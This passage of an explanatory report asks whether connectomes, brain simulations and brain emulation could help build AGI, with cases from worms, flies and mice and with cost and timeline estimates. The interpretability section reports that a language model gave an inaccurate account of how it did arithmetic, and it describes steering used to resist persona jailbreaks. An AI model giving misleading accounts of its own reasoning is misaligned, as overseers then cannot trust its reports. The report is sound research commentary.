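If they are right, the complexity brake mainly slows the study of what adult brains have learned, which a builder of AGI doesn't need to reverse engineer. The adult brain of a French chemist, for example, contains a great deal of French and chemistry, but the builder can get both from books. The builder needs whatever enabled the chemist to learn them.

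In a 2022 series on brain-like AGI, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes estimated that about 96% of the human brain by volume, including the cortex and cerebellum, starts life with nothing useful in it and learns during the person's lifetime. The rest, mostly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate circuits that steer the learning with rewards, drives and reflexes. If he is right, someone building AGI would have to discover a few learning algorithms rather than the contents of a hundred billion cells. His figure depends on which regions he counts as learning, and neuroscientists such as Zador think evolution gives animals considerably more built-in structure.

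Marblestone thinks much of the brain's evolved complexity lies in its loss functions, and he cites cell types as evidence. Mouse brain atlases published in 2023 show a greater variety of neurons in the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain than in the cortex. This would be expected if the older regions contained many detailed innate instructions and the cortex contained one general learning system. But the older regions also control breathing, temperature and hormones, and they might need many cell types for that even if they supplied no rewards for learning.

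He also describes how innate rewards could apply to things an animal's ancestors never encountered. An innate circuit might make an animal flinch when something small scuttles across its skin. A learning area predicts when the flinch will come, and gradually learns to respond to the sight of a spider and then, in people, to the word "spider". The genome needs to specify only the crude detector, since the other responses are learned.

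This idea brings back some of the complexity that Lillicrap and Kording hoped to avoid. If the brain's learning rule is simple but its rewards are numerous and strange, someone who found only the rule might build a system that learns slowly or learns the wrong things. Developers may not need human rewards, though. They currently write their own, and hunger or a fear of spiders would be little use to a system that proves theorems. The innate rewards worth finding are the ones that make children explore, imitate and pay attention to people, and neuroscientists know little about how those work.

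Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who has long advocated brain emulation, doubts that looking for high-level principles is an easier option. He compares inferring them from behaviour to studying a chip through five chosen programs. The 6502 chip has a mode for decimal arithmetic, but someone who watched five programs that never used it would have no reason to suspect that it existed. Their theory of the chip could explain all five programs and fail on a sixth that used decimal mode. Similarly, a theory of learning based on mazes and reaching tasks might omit what people use to learn physics.

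Koene's argument is a good reason not to trust a theory that only fits existing experiments. But a theory of learning is easier to test than a theory of what some neuron represents, because engineers can build it and see whether it learns. They can try it on tasks that played no part in its design, without having to prove that the brain works the same way. Most of the brain-inspired learning rules that researchers have tested so far have not beaten backpropagation, so the simple rule that Lillicrap and Kording hope for remains a conjecture. Koene prefers to copy the brain without understanding it, but that requires knowing which details to copy, and the worm study shows that even a nearly complete wiring diagram leaves out some that matter.

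### Artificial networks as a test case

Large language models, like brains, acquire most of their structure by learning, but researchers can inspect them completely. They can read every weight, record every unit, replay the same input as often as necessary and change any number to see what happens. The models are still hard to explain, which suggests that limited measurement is not the main obstacle to understanding brains.

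They aren't, partly because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain how networks work inside, have dealt with this by breaking the activity a of a whole layer into a sum of "features":

a ≈ Σₖ fₖdₖ

Each dₖ is a fixed pattern of activity, and fₖ is how strongly that pattern is present. The method, called a sparse autoencoder, learns millions of patterns but uses only a few at a time. It does this by minimising

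‖a − Σₖ fₖdₖ‖² + λ Σₖ |fₖ|

The first part penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features at once. People can often recognise what a feature stands for, such as Texas or a mistake in computer code.

In March 2025, Anthropic researchers used a related method to trace how features affected one another in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. When the model completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Texas features became active and led to the answer, Austin. When the researchers replaced these with California features, the model answered Sacramento. To add 36 and 59, it used one path to estimate the total and another to work out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, it described the standard school method of carrying the one.

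This is better than anything Jonas and Kording got from their chip, because the researchers found intermediate steps and confirmed them by intervening. But they reported a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and explaining a prompt of a few dozen words could take hours. Features also leave part of the network's activity unexplained. In the same month, a Google DeepMind team found that sparse autoencoders were worse at detecting harmful requests than a simple classifier trained directly on the model's activity, and decided to give that line of research a lower priority.

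In November 2025, OpenAI researchers described small language models that they had trained with most weights forced to zero, to make the models easier to explain. The circuits for simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it, were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models of similar quality, and the researchers could trace some of them from start to finish. Sparse wiring seems to help here, as it did with the fly's visual system, so in this respect brains may be easier to explain than standard language models. However, the team estimated that the sparse models needed a hundred to a thousand times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability.

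An incomplete explanation can still be useful. In January 2026, Christina Lu and colleagues, working with Anthropic, found a direction in several models' activity that tracked how closely each model was behaving like its usual helpful assistant. Without needing to know how the rest of the network worked, they made the models less likely to give harmful answers when users tried to draw them into another persona by keeping the activity within its normal range along that direction.

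The difficulty of explaining language models suggests that complete recordings of a human brain would not, by themselves, explain intelligence. It also supports Lillicrap and Kording's advice about what to study, because engineers built these models using only an architecture, a training objective and a great deal of text, without an account of what the finished weights would do.

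## Simulating whole animals, from worm to mouse

Researchers have tried to simulate nervous systems without first fully explaining how they work, starting with the worm *C. elegans* and moving on to the fruit fly and parts of the mouse brain. The models vary widely in how much is based on data from the animal rather than filled in by the builders.

### From tissue to a running model

To map a connectome, technicians stain a dead brain with heavy metals, set it in resin, cut it into very thin slices and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. The fruit fly brain used for most current models was cut into about 7,000 slices, each around 40 nanometres thick. The images are sharp enough to show neurons' finest branches and the synapses between them, according to *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (2024).

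Software then aligns the images and follows each neuron from slice to slice. It sometimes merges two neurons or loses a branch, so people have to proofread the result. Scientists and volunteers did this for FlyWire, the project that mapped this fly's brain. Another program looks for synapses. According to *The exponential distance rule-based network model predicts topology*, the program's developers claim that about 95% of the connections are right if one ignores pairs of neurons joined by fewer than five synapses.

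The images don't directly show whether a synapse excites or inhibits the next cell. A third program estimates which chemical each synapse releases based on its appearance, and modellers use that estimate to give the connection a plus or minus sign. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) treated acetylcholine as excitatory, and GABA and glutamate as inhibitory. But glutamate can excite or inhibit cells in flies, and about 24% of the fly's neurons use it. When the team treated glutamate as excitatory instead, the false alarms in one set of predictions rose from 1% to 16%.

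Next, the builders choose equations for the neurons. A simple model gives each neuron a single voltage, while a multi-compartment model divides it into many short sections, each with its own voltage. If the animal is to move, they also need a body, which usually runs in a physics engine that calculates forces and contacts. A wiring diagram doesn't specify how strongly a touch on a leg should activate each sensory neuron or how much force each motor neuron should produce, so the builders have to choose these values.

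### How many inputs make a model neuron fire

Shiu's team used the leaky integrate-and-fire model, the same basic kind of neuron as on neuromorphic chips. Its voltage v leaks back towards a resting value, and its input g fades even faster:

dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

When an upstream neuron fires, g rises by 0.275 millivolts (mV) for every synapse between the two cells, or falls by the same amount if the upstream neuron is inhibitory. The resting voltage is −52 mV, T is 20 milliseconds and τ is 5 milliseconds. When v reaches −45 mV, the neuron fires, returns to −52 mV and can't respond for 2.2 milliseconds.

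The neuron therefore has to climb 7 mV. If each synapse raised the voltage directly, 26 of them would be enough, because 7 / 0.275 ≈ 25.5. But each synapse raises g, and g fades before the voltage can catch up. After a sudden jump in g from 0 to g₀, the solution, with t in milliseconds, is

v − V_rest = (g₀/3) × (e^(−t/20) − e^(−t/5))

This peaks after about 9 milliseconds at only 0.157 g₀. To reach the threshold, g₀ must be about 44.5 mV, which takes

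44.5 / 0.275 ≈ 162 simultaneous synapses

The 162 synapses needn't come from different neurons, since one neuron often makes many synapses onto another. Repeated firing also reduces the number of synapses needed. If n synapses each receive r spikes a second, g averages n × r × 0.275 × 0.005 mV, which reaches 7 mV when n × r is about 5,100. At 100 spikes a second, about 51 synapses are enough.

The team took every number in these equations from earlier measurements and models except 0.275 mV. They tuned that one so that a strong taste of sugar would make a certain feeding neuron fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. Raising or lowering it by 30% reduced the model's accuracy by only a few points.

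### Two virtual worms

OpenWorm, an international open-source project, has been building a virtual *C. elegans* since 2011. *OpenWorm* (Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues, 2014) describes the project's aim as understanding how the worm's behaviour emerges from its physiology. The software is modular, so anyone with better data can replace one part without changing the rest. A 2018 overview, also titled *OpenWorm*, describes how the project joins its two main parts: c302, which builds networks of model neurons, and Sibernetic, a soft body that moves through simulated liquid or gel. Researchers can delete a synapse or a cell in such a model and see what changes.

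The worm was an obvious place to start because it is small, but its neurons are hard to model. Most of them respond in a graded way instead of firing spikes, so a model has to get the shape of each response right, and the wiring diagram doesn't provide that information.

BAAIWorm, published in December 2024, is a more detailed attempt. The National Biomedical Imaging Center's *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans* describes it as simulating the entire 302-neuron nervous system, with separate compartments for each neuron's dendrites, cell body and axon. The team repeatedly adjusted the strengths and delays of the connections until the model's electrical behaviour resembled recordings from real worms. The simulated body consists of 3,341 small tetrahedra and has 96 muscles, in four groups of 24. As the worm moves, the concentration of food around it changes,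 which alters the activity of its sensory neurons and so its next movement. When the team altered the model's synapses, the worm moved differently.

BAAIWorm links brain, body and surroundings in a closed loop. But its builders adjusted the connections to fit the recordings, so the fit is weak evidence that they found the real worm's settings. Randi and colleagues' experiments give a specific reason to doubt that they did, because the wiring predicted living worms' responses badly even with fitted connection strengths.

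*From small brains to smart machines*, a 2026 review, suggests that this kind of worm model could guide the design of small, robust networks for tasks such as robot navigation. A worm-like controller would have to do better than the methods robots already use to navigate.

### A fly's brain from its wiring

Shiu's team applied the integrate-and-fire equations to nearly the whole brain of a fly. The model had no body, so they looked at circuits that run from sensory neurons to neurons that control a known movement. A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, or feeding tube, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment. When the team activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, MN9 fired in every run. After they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, MN9 fired in only 1 of 100 runs, so the response depends on this fly's particular wiring.

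They also tested predictions in living flies, using light to activate 106 types of neuron one at a time. The model predicted that 11 types would make a fly lift its proboscis, and 10 of them did. Of the 95 types predicted to do nothing, four produced the movement. The model was therefore right about 95% of the types, but predicting no movement every time would have been right for 87%, because most types had no effect. Across all 164 predictions they could check, 91% were right, or 84% excluding this experiment.

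One of the model's correct predictions would have been hard to guess, because earlier work had suggested that taste neurons labelled Ir94e attract flies to food with a little salt. In the model, these neurons inhibited feeding, though not enough to overcome a strong taste of sugar. Shiu and colleagues activated them in real flies and found the same.

The circuit for cleaning the antennae shows why it helps to simulate the whole network. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons, JO-CE and JO-F, make 103 and 78 synapses onto a cell that triggers grooming. If the JO-F neurons all fired 100 times a second, their 78 synapses alone would push the cell an average of 10.7 mV above rest, past the 7 mV it needs to fire. But in the full model JO-F barely activated the cell, and recordings from flies showed the same. The model contains three neurons that JO-F excites and that probably inhibit the grooming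 cell. Silencing them in the simulation let JO-F activate the cell, although nobody had yet tried this in a fly.

Some of the model's mistakes may come from its simplifications. No neuron in the model fires without input, so inhibiting one that is already silent has no effect. This may be why the model failed to predict that a cell type called Phantom makes flies extend their proboscis, possibly by switching off another inhibitory cell. Its predictions for a cell called Usnea were also poor, perhaps because Usnea uses neuropeptides, which the model leaves out. The model also omits hunger, learning and direct electrical links between cells, and every neuron follows the same equations with the same settings. Shiu's team doesn't trust the model's absolute firing rates and prefers to compare conditions, such as sugar with and without a bitter taste.

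### Why the fly's neuron count varies

Published neuron counts for the fly range from about 125,000 to almost 167,000, mostly because they describe different maps. *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila* gives the numbers for two versions of the FlyWire map, which comes from one female. In the earlier version, 630, the optic lobes behind the eyes were about 80% complete, and most of the missing cells were light receptors. Shiu's team used the proofread neurons from that version. The optic lobes are complete in version 783, which is the source of the usual figure of 140,000.

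Newer maps add the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. *Complete Drosophila Nervous System Mapped* (Neuroscience News) reports on a June 2026 map and puts the fly's nervous system at around 160,000 neurons. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, September 2026) presents a map of a male fly.

| Map or model | What it covers | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
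| Shiu and colleagues' model | Brain, from FlyWire version 630 | 127,400 |
| FlyWire version 630 | Brain, optic lobes incomplete | 127,978 |
| FlyWire version 783 | Brain | 139,255 |
| June 2026 map | Brain and nerve cord | about 160,000 |
| Berg and colleagues' map | Male brain and nerve cord | 166,691 |

The remaining differences probably reflect sex, variation between individual flies and each team's rules for which cells to include. Connection counts vary even more, because some teams count synapses and others count pairs of connected neurons. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* gives 125 million synaptic connections for the male, while version 630 has 2.6 million connected pairs after weak connections are removed.

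### A fly's eye that learns its missing numbers

Lappalainen and colleagues' motion-detecting network covers the pathways behind one of the fly's eyes, with 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. The eye repeats the same small circuit across its surface, so the team let neurons of the same type share parameters. This left only 734 parameters to train, two for each neuron type and one for the strength of a synapse between each connected pair of types.

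They showed the network scenes from an animated film and used backpropagation to adjust the 734 numbers until a small second network, the decoder, could determine from its activity how the picture was moving. The decoder saw only the activity at a single instant, so the simulated neurons had to make the comparison between moments that detecting motion requires.

The team trained 50 versions of the network, which settled on different settings. Together, they correctly predicted whether a cell responds more to light or to dark for all 32 cell types in which experiments had established this. They also identified the fly's known direction-sensitive cells, T4 and T5. Removing either the detailed wiring or the training made the predictions worse. With the right wiring but random settings, the network still predicted preferences for light or dark, but not for direction. When trained with only a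 rough list of which cell types connect, it predicted the neurons' activity poorly.

### A cubic millimetre of mouse, and a whole cortex

Mapping a mouse brain is far harder than mapping a fly brain. The largest piece of mouse brain that researchers have mapped in full detail is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex from the MICrONS project, which a US intelligence research agency funded partly in the hope of improving machine learning. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) reports that the piece contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million automatically detected synapses. A mouse has about 70 million neurons, so this is less than 0.2% of them.

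Before slicing the tissue, the MICrONS researchers recorded the activity of about 75,000 of its neurons while the mouse watched films. They found that neurons with similar responses were more likely to be connected. Some of the same researchers also trained a deep network on recordings from several mice, and it predicted how neurons would respond to new films. The network didn't use the wiring, so it is a simulation and not an emulation.

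In November 2025 the Allen Institute, a research centre in Seattle, and its Japanese partners announced a simulation of an entire mouse cortex on Fugaku, one of the world's fastest supercomputers. The institute says the simulation has almost ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 regions. UEC (2025), the partner university in Tokyo, cites the conference paper, whose title gives the figure as 9 million neurons. Each neuron is divided into many compartments, and the program tracks the flow of charged particles through them.

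That is about 2,900 synapses per neuron. The ratio in the MICrONS tissue is about 4,400, so the simulation isn't far from realistic in this respect. But nobody has mapped the synapses of a whole mouse cortex. The builders used the institute's databases of cell types and pathways between regions, and had to generate the links between individual neurons from statistics. The simulated cortex is at rest, with no body and no task to perform.

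The Allen Institute calls the model a "virtual copy", which goes too far because its wiring is estimated. Anton Arkhipov, one of the project's leaders, more cautiously described it as a technical milestone that makes larger models look achievable. The work shows that computers can run detailed models of this size, but not that the model's activity would match a particular mouse's, because the builders had no complete map of any mouse's wiring.

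### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

Researchers have promised more than this from big simulations before. Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss university EPFL, founded the Blue Brain Project in 2005 to build detailed models of brain tissue. In 2009 he told an audience that a full model of the human brain was possible within ten years.

Blue Brain's main result was a 2015 model of about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses in a third of a cubic millimetre of a young rat's cortex. Since the team had no connectome, it placed model neurons according to measured densities and added synapses where the neurons' branches came close together, following rules taken from experiments. The model reproduced some findings that its builders hadn't used to build it, including how changes in calcium can shift the tissue between synchronised and irregular activity. But critics doubted that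 so much detail explained anything, because the simulated tissue performed no task. Later versions grew to several million neurons, but the project ended in 2024 without simulating a whole mouse or human brain in the same detail.

Markram also led the bid for the Human Brain Project, which the European Union chose in 2013 as a ten-year flagship with a planned budget of about €1 billion. Its best-known goal was to simulate the human brain. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter that objected to the project's narrow focus and management and threatened a boycott. Mediators largely agreed with them. New managers took over and turned the project towards shared tools.

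The Human Brain Project closed in 2023 after spending about €600 million. It produced a detailed atlas of the human brain, a shared computing platform called EBRAINS, two large neuromorphic computers and personalised models that may help surgeons decide where to operate for epilepsy. Neuroscientists use some of these, but none is a simulated human brain. The failure doesn't prove that such a simulation is impossible, since the project never had the data on the brain's wiring or the recordings it needed, and more computing power couldn't make up for their absence.

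### What would count as an emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues propose minimum requirements for a brain emulation. The model must

- include nearly all of the brain's neurons
- follow an accurate map of its synapses
- represent the differences between types of cell
- give each neuron at least a simple model of its own
- run at the timescale of spikes.

None of the mammal or fly models described so far clearly meets all five criteria. The Fugaku model covers only the cortex and lacks a measured synaptic map, and Lappalainen's covers only part of the visual system. Shiu's comes closest. It includes most of the brain's neurons, follows the measured synaptic map and produces spikes, but its neurons differ only in their connections and in whether they excite or inhibit other neurons.

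After meeting the list, researchers would still have to check the model's activity against recordings from a whole brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that nobody has individually recorded at least 95% of any animal's neurons. The best recordings cover about 80% of the brain in young zebrafish and half of the neurons in the worm, and they are usually too slow to catch single spikes. The report isn't neutral, because its co-authors include Arkhipov and Shiu, who holds shares in the brain-emulation company Eon Systems. But it sets a standard that their own models don't yet meet.

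### Eon's "uploaded" fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco start-up, released a video of a virtual fly walking across sand, stopping to clean itself and eating a piece of banana, with simulated neurons flickering beside it. The company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote on X that it had uploaded a fruit fly. Shiu is the company's head of engineering, and his model is the main part of the fly's brain.

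The company's technical post is much more modest. In Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), the team describes joining existing models of the brain, the visual system and the body. The body, called NeuroMechFly, has 87 joints and comes from X-ray scans of a real fly. The parts work together in a loop:

1. An event in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar or "dust" landing on an antenna, activates the matching sensory neurons.
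2. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds.
3. Software reads a few chosen neurons and turns their activity into commands such as "turn" or "groom".
4. The body carries out the commands for 15 milliseconds, which changes what the fly senses.

A signal takes 1.8 milliseconds to cross a synapse in Shiu's model, so it can pass through about eight neurons in each 15-millisecond step. That is enough for simple reactions to taste, but a real fly beats its wings about three times in one step, and Eon acknowledges that the step may be too long for some behaviours.

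The third step matters most. More than 1,000 descending neurons carry signals out of a fly's brain, and Eon uses only a handful of them. Neurons called DNa01 and DNa02 control steering, oDN1 sets forward speed, and others trigger grooming. MN9, the motor neuron from the sugar experiments, represents feeding. Eon compares these neurons to a car's steering wheel, accelerator and brake. Separate controllers, rather than these neurons, work out the movements of all six legs. The controllers were trained beforehand to imitate real flies.

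In a living fly, circuits in the nerve cord turn such commands into steps. Preserving Hope's *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* gives the nerve cord about 15,000 neurons, and Eon simulates none of them. The company also set by hand how strongly each chosen neuron affects the body. It calls the visual activity "decorative" because what the simulated fly sees hardly affects its behaviour. Neurons that detect an approaching object can activate escape neurons in the brain model, but the body has no escape behaviour. Learning, hunger and hormones are largely missing, so the simulated fly can't get better at finding food.

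Preserving Hope argues that the video would look much the same if a short script replaced the brain: groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk forward. This is a fair criticism of the video as evidence, but the brain model still has value, because Shiu's team had already shown that the path from sugar to MN9 depends on the fly's wiring. The video adds a body to that path, but it can't show how much of the fly's behaviour comes from the wiring.

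Andregg replied that there are different levels of upload. Preserving Hope answers that, by that standard, Shiu's 2024 model was already a partial upload, and "upload" would mean little more than "model". Shiu told The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* that it was fair to say this is "not a full blown copy of a fly". He would rather call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

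The Transmitter also reports that Eon used deep reinforcement learning to join the parts, but Eon describes controllers trained by imitation and links chosen by hand. The accounts may overlap, because engineers often use reinforcement learning to train a virtual body to imitate an animal. Either way, the training that matters for walking took place outside the simulated brain.

### The digital sphinx

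Two weeks after Eon's announcement, Bingni Brunton's team at the University of Washington responded with a deliberately absurd model. *The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, 2026) describes connecting the wiring of a worm's nervous system to the body of a fly. Worms have no legs, and a fly uses more motor neurons to control its legs than a worm has neurons in total. The model fly still walked, with realistic joint movements and coordinated legs.

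The team kept the worm's wiring fixed. In the fly's body, 148 sensors measured the angles of its legs and body and how fast they were changing. The team mixed these signals at random and sent them to the worm's 82 sensory neurons, including ones that in a real worm detect smells. A separate artificial network, the decoder, turned the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces at 42 points on the fly's legs. In outline, with s for the sensor readings and x for the activity of the worm's neurons,

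x_next = F(Wx, Ps)

forces = D(x)

The worm's wiring W and the random mixing P never changed. Reinforcement learning adjusted only the decoder D, rewarding it when the legs moved like those of real flies.

This works because the worm's network only has to pass on information about the legs without losing too much of it. Suppose a joint has an angle of 0.6 and a speed of 0.8, which together show where the leg is in its stride. Mix them into two new numbers:

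a = 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.2

b = 3 × 0.6 − 0.8 = 1.0

The angle is (a + 2b)/7 and the speed is (3a − b)/7, even though a and b look meaningless. A decoder can learn to undo such a mixture, or to compute the right force directly from the mixed numbers. The worm's network is more complicated and loses some detail, but in steady walking the legs move together in a repeating cycle, so a few numbers describe most of their movement. The simulated worm neurons also showed strong rhythms, because the stepping legs were driving them.

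Brunton and colleagues conclude that realistic behaviour is possible without realistic biology. They add that a randomly connected network would have done just as well as the worm's, since all the learning happened in the decoder. That is likely, but they didn't test it.

The journal eLife published the paper with three reviews in August. Its editors called the work valuable and the evidence for its basic claim solid. One reviewer thought Brunton's team was well justified in challenging Eon but that its own model lacked rigour, and asked the team to try a random network, a shuffled connectome or another simple system in place of the worm. The reviewer added that imitating a short stretch of behaviour may not be hard, and that the criticism also applies to academic models trained this way.

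Another reviewer suggested that the worm's wiring might have contributed after all. Worms crawl by bending rhythmically, and the decoder could have used circuits that produce rhythms. If so, the approach might fail for behaviour that doesn't repeat, such as navigating by sight. A control with random wiring would also help settle this.

The sphinx also differs from Eon's fly, which has a fly's wiring and uses neurons with known roles in turning, grooming and feeding. The sphinx shows only that Eon's video can't establish that the wiring matters. The third reviewer asked how Brunton's team could have recognised a meaningless model if they hadn't deliberately built one. They couldn't have told from its walking, but they might have found out by changing the brain. Shiu's team shuffled the connections in their model and nearly always lost the response to sugar, and Lappalainen's team used a decoder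 that couldn't detect motion by itself. Eon could run its fly with shuffled wiring, or with Preserving Hope's script in place of the brain, and compare the results with real flies in situations that weren't used to set up the model.

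## Whether a wiring diagram or a brain emulation would help build AGI

A working emulation of a human brain would be an AGI if it could do the intellectual work that people do. A wiring diagram could help much sooner if engineers found designs in it that improve ordinary AI systems. Nobody is close to emulating a human brain, so researchers have to judge the prospects of doing so from data, costs and timelines. They can already test designs from a wiring diagram by shuffling a network's connections and checking whether it still works as well.

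### Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap

In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, published a roadmap for whole brain emulation. They proposed scanning a preserved brain, building a model from the scan, and running the model in a simulated body, an approach researchers have since tried with flies. They argued that this would require understanding the brain's parts but not how those parts produce intelligence.

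The computing power needed to emulate a human brain depends on how much biological detail the emulation must include. "Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap" (2008) estimates about 10¹⁸ FLOP per second for a network of simple spiking neurons, 10²² if each neuron must be modeled as many electrical compartments, and 10²⁵ if the model must also include the chemistry inside cells. The fastest supercomputers passed the lowest of these figures in 2022.

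According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the main barrier is now experimental data, not hardware. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* describes a 2024 simulation at Fudan University in China with 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain. It ran on 14,000 graphics chips at 1/120 of real speed. But the team had no wiring diagram, so it extrapolated the connections from an MRI scan of one author's brain. The scan was far too coarse to show individual cells, and the simulated neurons had an average of 600 synapses each, between a tenth and a fifth as many as in a real brain.

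Recordings of activity are even further behind. Microscopes can follow about a million mouse neurons at 20 measurements a second, or 20 million measurements in total. Schons assumes that an emulation needs 200 a second from every neuron:

mouse: 7 × 10⁷ × 200 = 1.4 × 10¹⁰ per second, 700 times more

human: 8.6 × 10¹⁰ × 200 ≈ 1.7 × 10¹³ per second, 860,000 times more

Zanichelli and colleagues report that the capacity to collect such data has grown about fivefold per decade. At that rate, recording a whole mouse brain would be possible in about 40 years and a whole human brain in about 85.

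Brain emulation researchers therefore hope to predict how a neuron behaves from its shape, connections and molecules, which they can measure in dead tissue. The 2008 roadmap called for research on this, and Zanichelli and colleagues still list it as unsolved. To learn how structure relates to behavior, researchers need data on neural activity and wiring from the same animal. A team from Harvard, the Janelia research campus and Google recorded about 70,000 neurons in a young zebrafish as it performed tasks, then scanned the same brain with an electron microscope. Schons says the project has cost more than $10 million since 2019.

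Scanning also destroys the brain, so it captures the synapses at one moment but not the rules by which they change. Schons says an emulation must include those rules. Without them, a copied engineer might answer a question but would not remember it the next day, and so would struggle with any job that takes a week.

### The cost of mapping a mouse or a human

The first worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron, and recent maps of small animals have cost about $100 per neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues expect the price to approach $1 by 2030. For rodents, whose neurons are larger, proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per neuron today.

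| Cost per neuron | Mouse (70 million neurons) | Human (86 billion neurons) |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $70 billion | $86 trillion |
| $100 | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |
| $1 | $70 million | $86 billion |

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and proofreading the result another $7–21 billion. The total is roughly $100–300 per neuron, so the $100 row matches the cheapest version of its plan. Imaging would take twenty electron microscopes about five years, and the whole project could take 17 years.

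The price of mapping a fly's brain is a poor guide to the price of mapping a mouse's, which has 500 times as many neurons in 10,000 times the volume. Each mouse neuron therefore takes up about 20 times as much tissue, and its long branches give the tracing software more chances to make mistakes. A person can proofread a fly neuron in 20 to 30 minutes, but a mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more.

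Software could save most of this cost. Google's PATHFINDER is trained to recognize the shapes of real neurons and reject implausible joins between fragments, which cuts human proofreading about 80-fold. Dividing Wellcome's proofreading estimate by 80 gives $88–263 million, so the whole map would cost about $290–560 million.

Schons estimates a similar range in one place, in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, but elsewhere describes a path to a mouse map for $100 million. That path also relies on expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue until ordinary light microscopes can show its synapses, and on protein "barcodes" that give each neuron its own colour. Nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain this way. Even at $1 per neuron, a human map would cost $86 billion. The cost would have to fall to one cent per neuron to bring the total down to about $1 billion.

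### Whether emulation could arrive before AGI

Schons thinks researchers could build an accurate emulation of an animal with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fly or a young fish, in three to eight years, for around $100 million. If that succeeds, he expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these estimates optimistic, and the mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer.

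Many forecasters expect AGI sooner. In July 2026, Metaculus's forecast for the first general AI system was October 2032. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute that spring gave a median of 2050, while its superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, gave 2047. The survey's dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100 and use a demanding definition, under which the system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. So human emulation could come first if the later forecasts and Schons's optimistic date are both right, or if AI progress stalls.

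If AGI comes first, it could speed up emulation by proofreading maps and designing experiments. But technicians would still have to preserve, stain and image tissue, and Schons doubts that AI can speed up every step in such a long process.

An early emulation would also be expensive to use. Schons estimates that emulating a human brain with the simplest model neurons would take about 20,000 graphics chips. If each chip costs $2 an hour to rent, an hour of the emulation's work would cost $40,000 even at full speed, which is enough for a company to hire a large team of people.

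### Whether brain-like AI would come before emulation

Bostrom warned in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that research on brain emulation might lead to a different kind of AI first. Long before anyone could copy a human brain, researchers might learn enough about how it works to use some of its methods in a machine.

This is more likely if an emulation has to learn, because its builders would need to write down how each kind of synapse changes with activity. Engineers could then put those rules into their own network and train it, without waiting for a map of the human brain. If Schons's dates are right, they would probably have a working mouse emulation to experiment on for about a decade before a human one.

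The economist Robin Hanson, who imagined a society of emulated workers in *The Age of Em* (2016), thinks people could copy a brain before they understand it. He compares this to moving old software to a new computer. A programmer can write a program that imitates the old machine, and the software will run even if nobody knows how it works. Jonas and Kording's simulated chip fits this view, because it worked even though neuroscience's methods could not explain it.

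Hanson's comparison works less well for the brain's individual parts, because a programmer has the old machine's instruction manual, while neuroscientists have to work out the rules for neurons and synapses by experiment. An AI builder would want to know those rules. But a synapse's rule might work only with the brain's own wiring, rewards and course of development, in which case a builder would need much more of the emulation before getting anything useful.

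Researchers will almost certainly gain partial knowledge of how the brain works before they can emulate a human one, but nobody knows whether that knowledge will be enough to build AGI. Developers who use neither could also build AGI first.

### A search method based on a fly's sense of smell

A wiring diagram can also suggest a design directly. In similarity search, a computer looks for items like a given one, such as videos that resemble the one you just watched. Intagliata's *Insect Brain System Knows What You Want* reports that computer scientists used insights from the fruit fly's brain to make such searches more accurate.

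Saket Navlakha, Sanjoy Dasgupta and Charles Stevens published the method in 2017. It follows the circuit that identifies smells:

1. About 50 types of input neuron represent a smell as 50 numbers.
2. Each of roughly 2,000 Kenyon cells adds up about six of those numbers, chosen more or less at random.
3. An inhibitory neuron silences all but the most active 5% of the Kenyon cells. The remaining 100 or so form a tag for the smell.

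If x is the list of input numbers and M is a table of ones and zeros that records which inputs each cell receives, then

y = Mx

tag = the positions of the largest 5% of the numbers in y

Similar smells activate many of the same cells, so a computer can compare two items by counting the cells their tags share. The fly's circuit first expands 50 numbers into 2,000, whereas many earlier methods compressed each item into a shorter list of numbers.

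Shuffling the connections would make no difference here, because the algorithm already chooses them at random. The algorithm borrows the fly's general plan, in which many cells each receive a few inputs and then compete until only a few stay active. Researchers learned this plan before a complete connectome of the adult fly's brain existed. In 2020 another team improved the method by learning the connections from data, which gives engineers a good reason not to copy the fly's.

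### Worm-inspired controllers and Liquid AI

Ramin Hasani, Mathias Lechner and their colleagues took ideas from *C. elegans*. In their liquid networks, a neuron's state x changes according to

dx/dt = −(1/τ + f)x + fA

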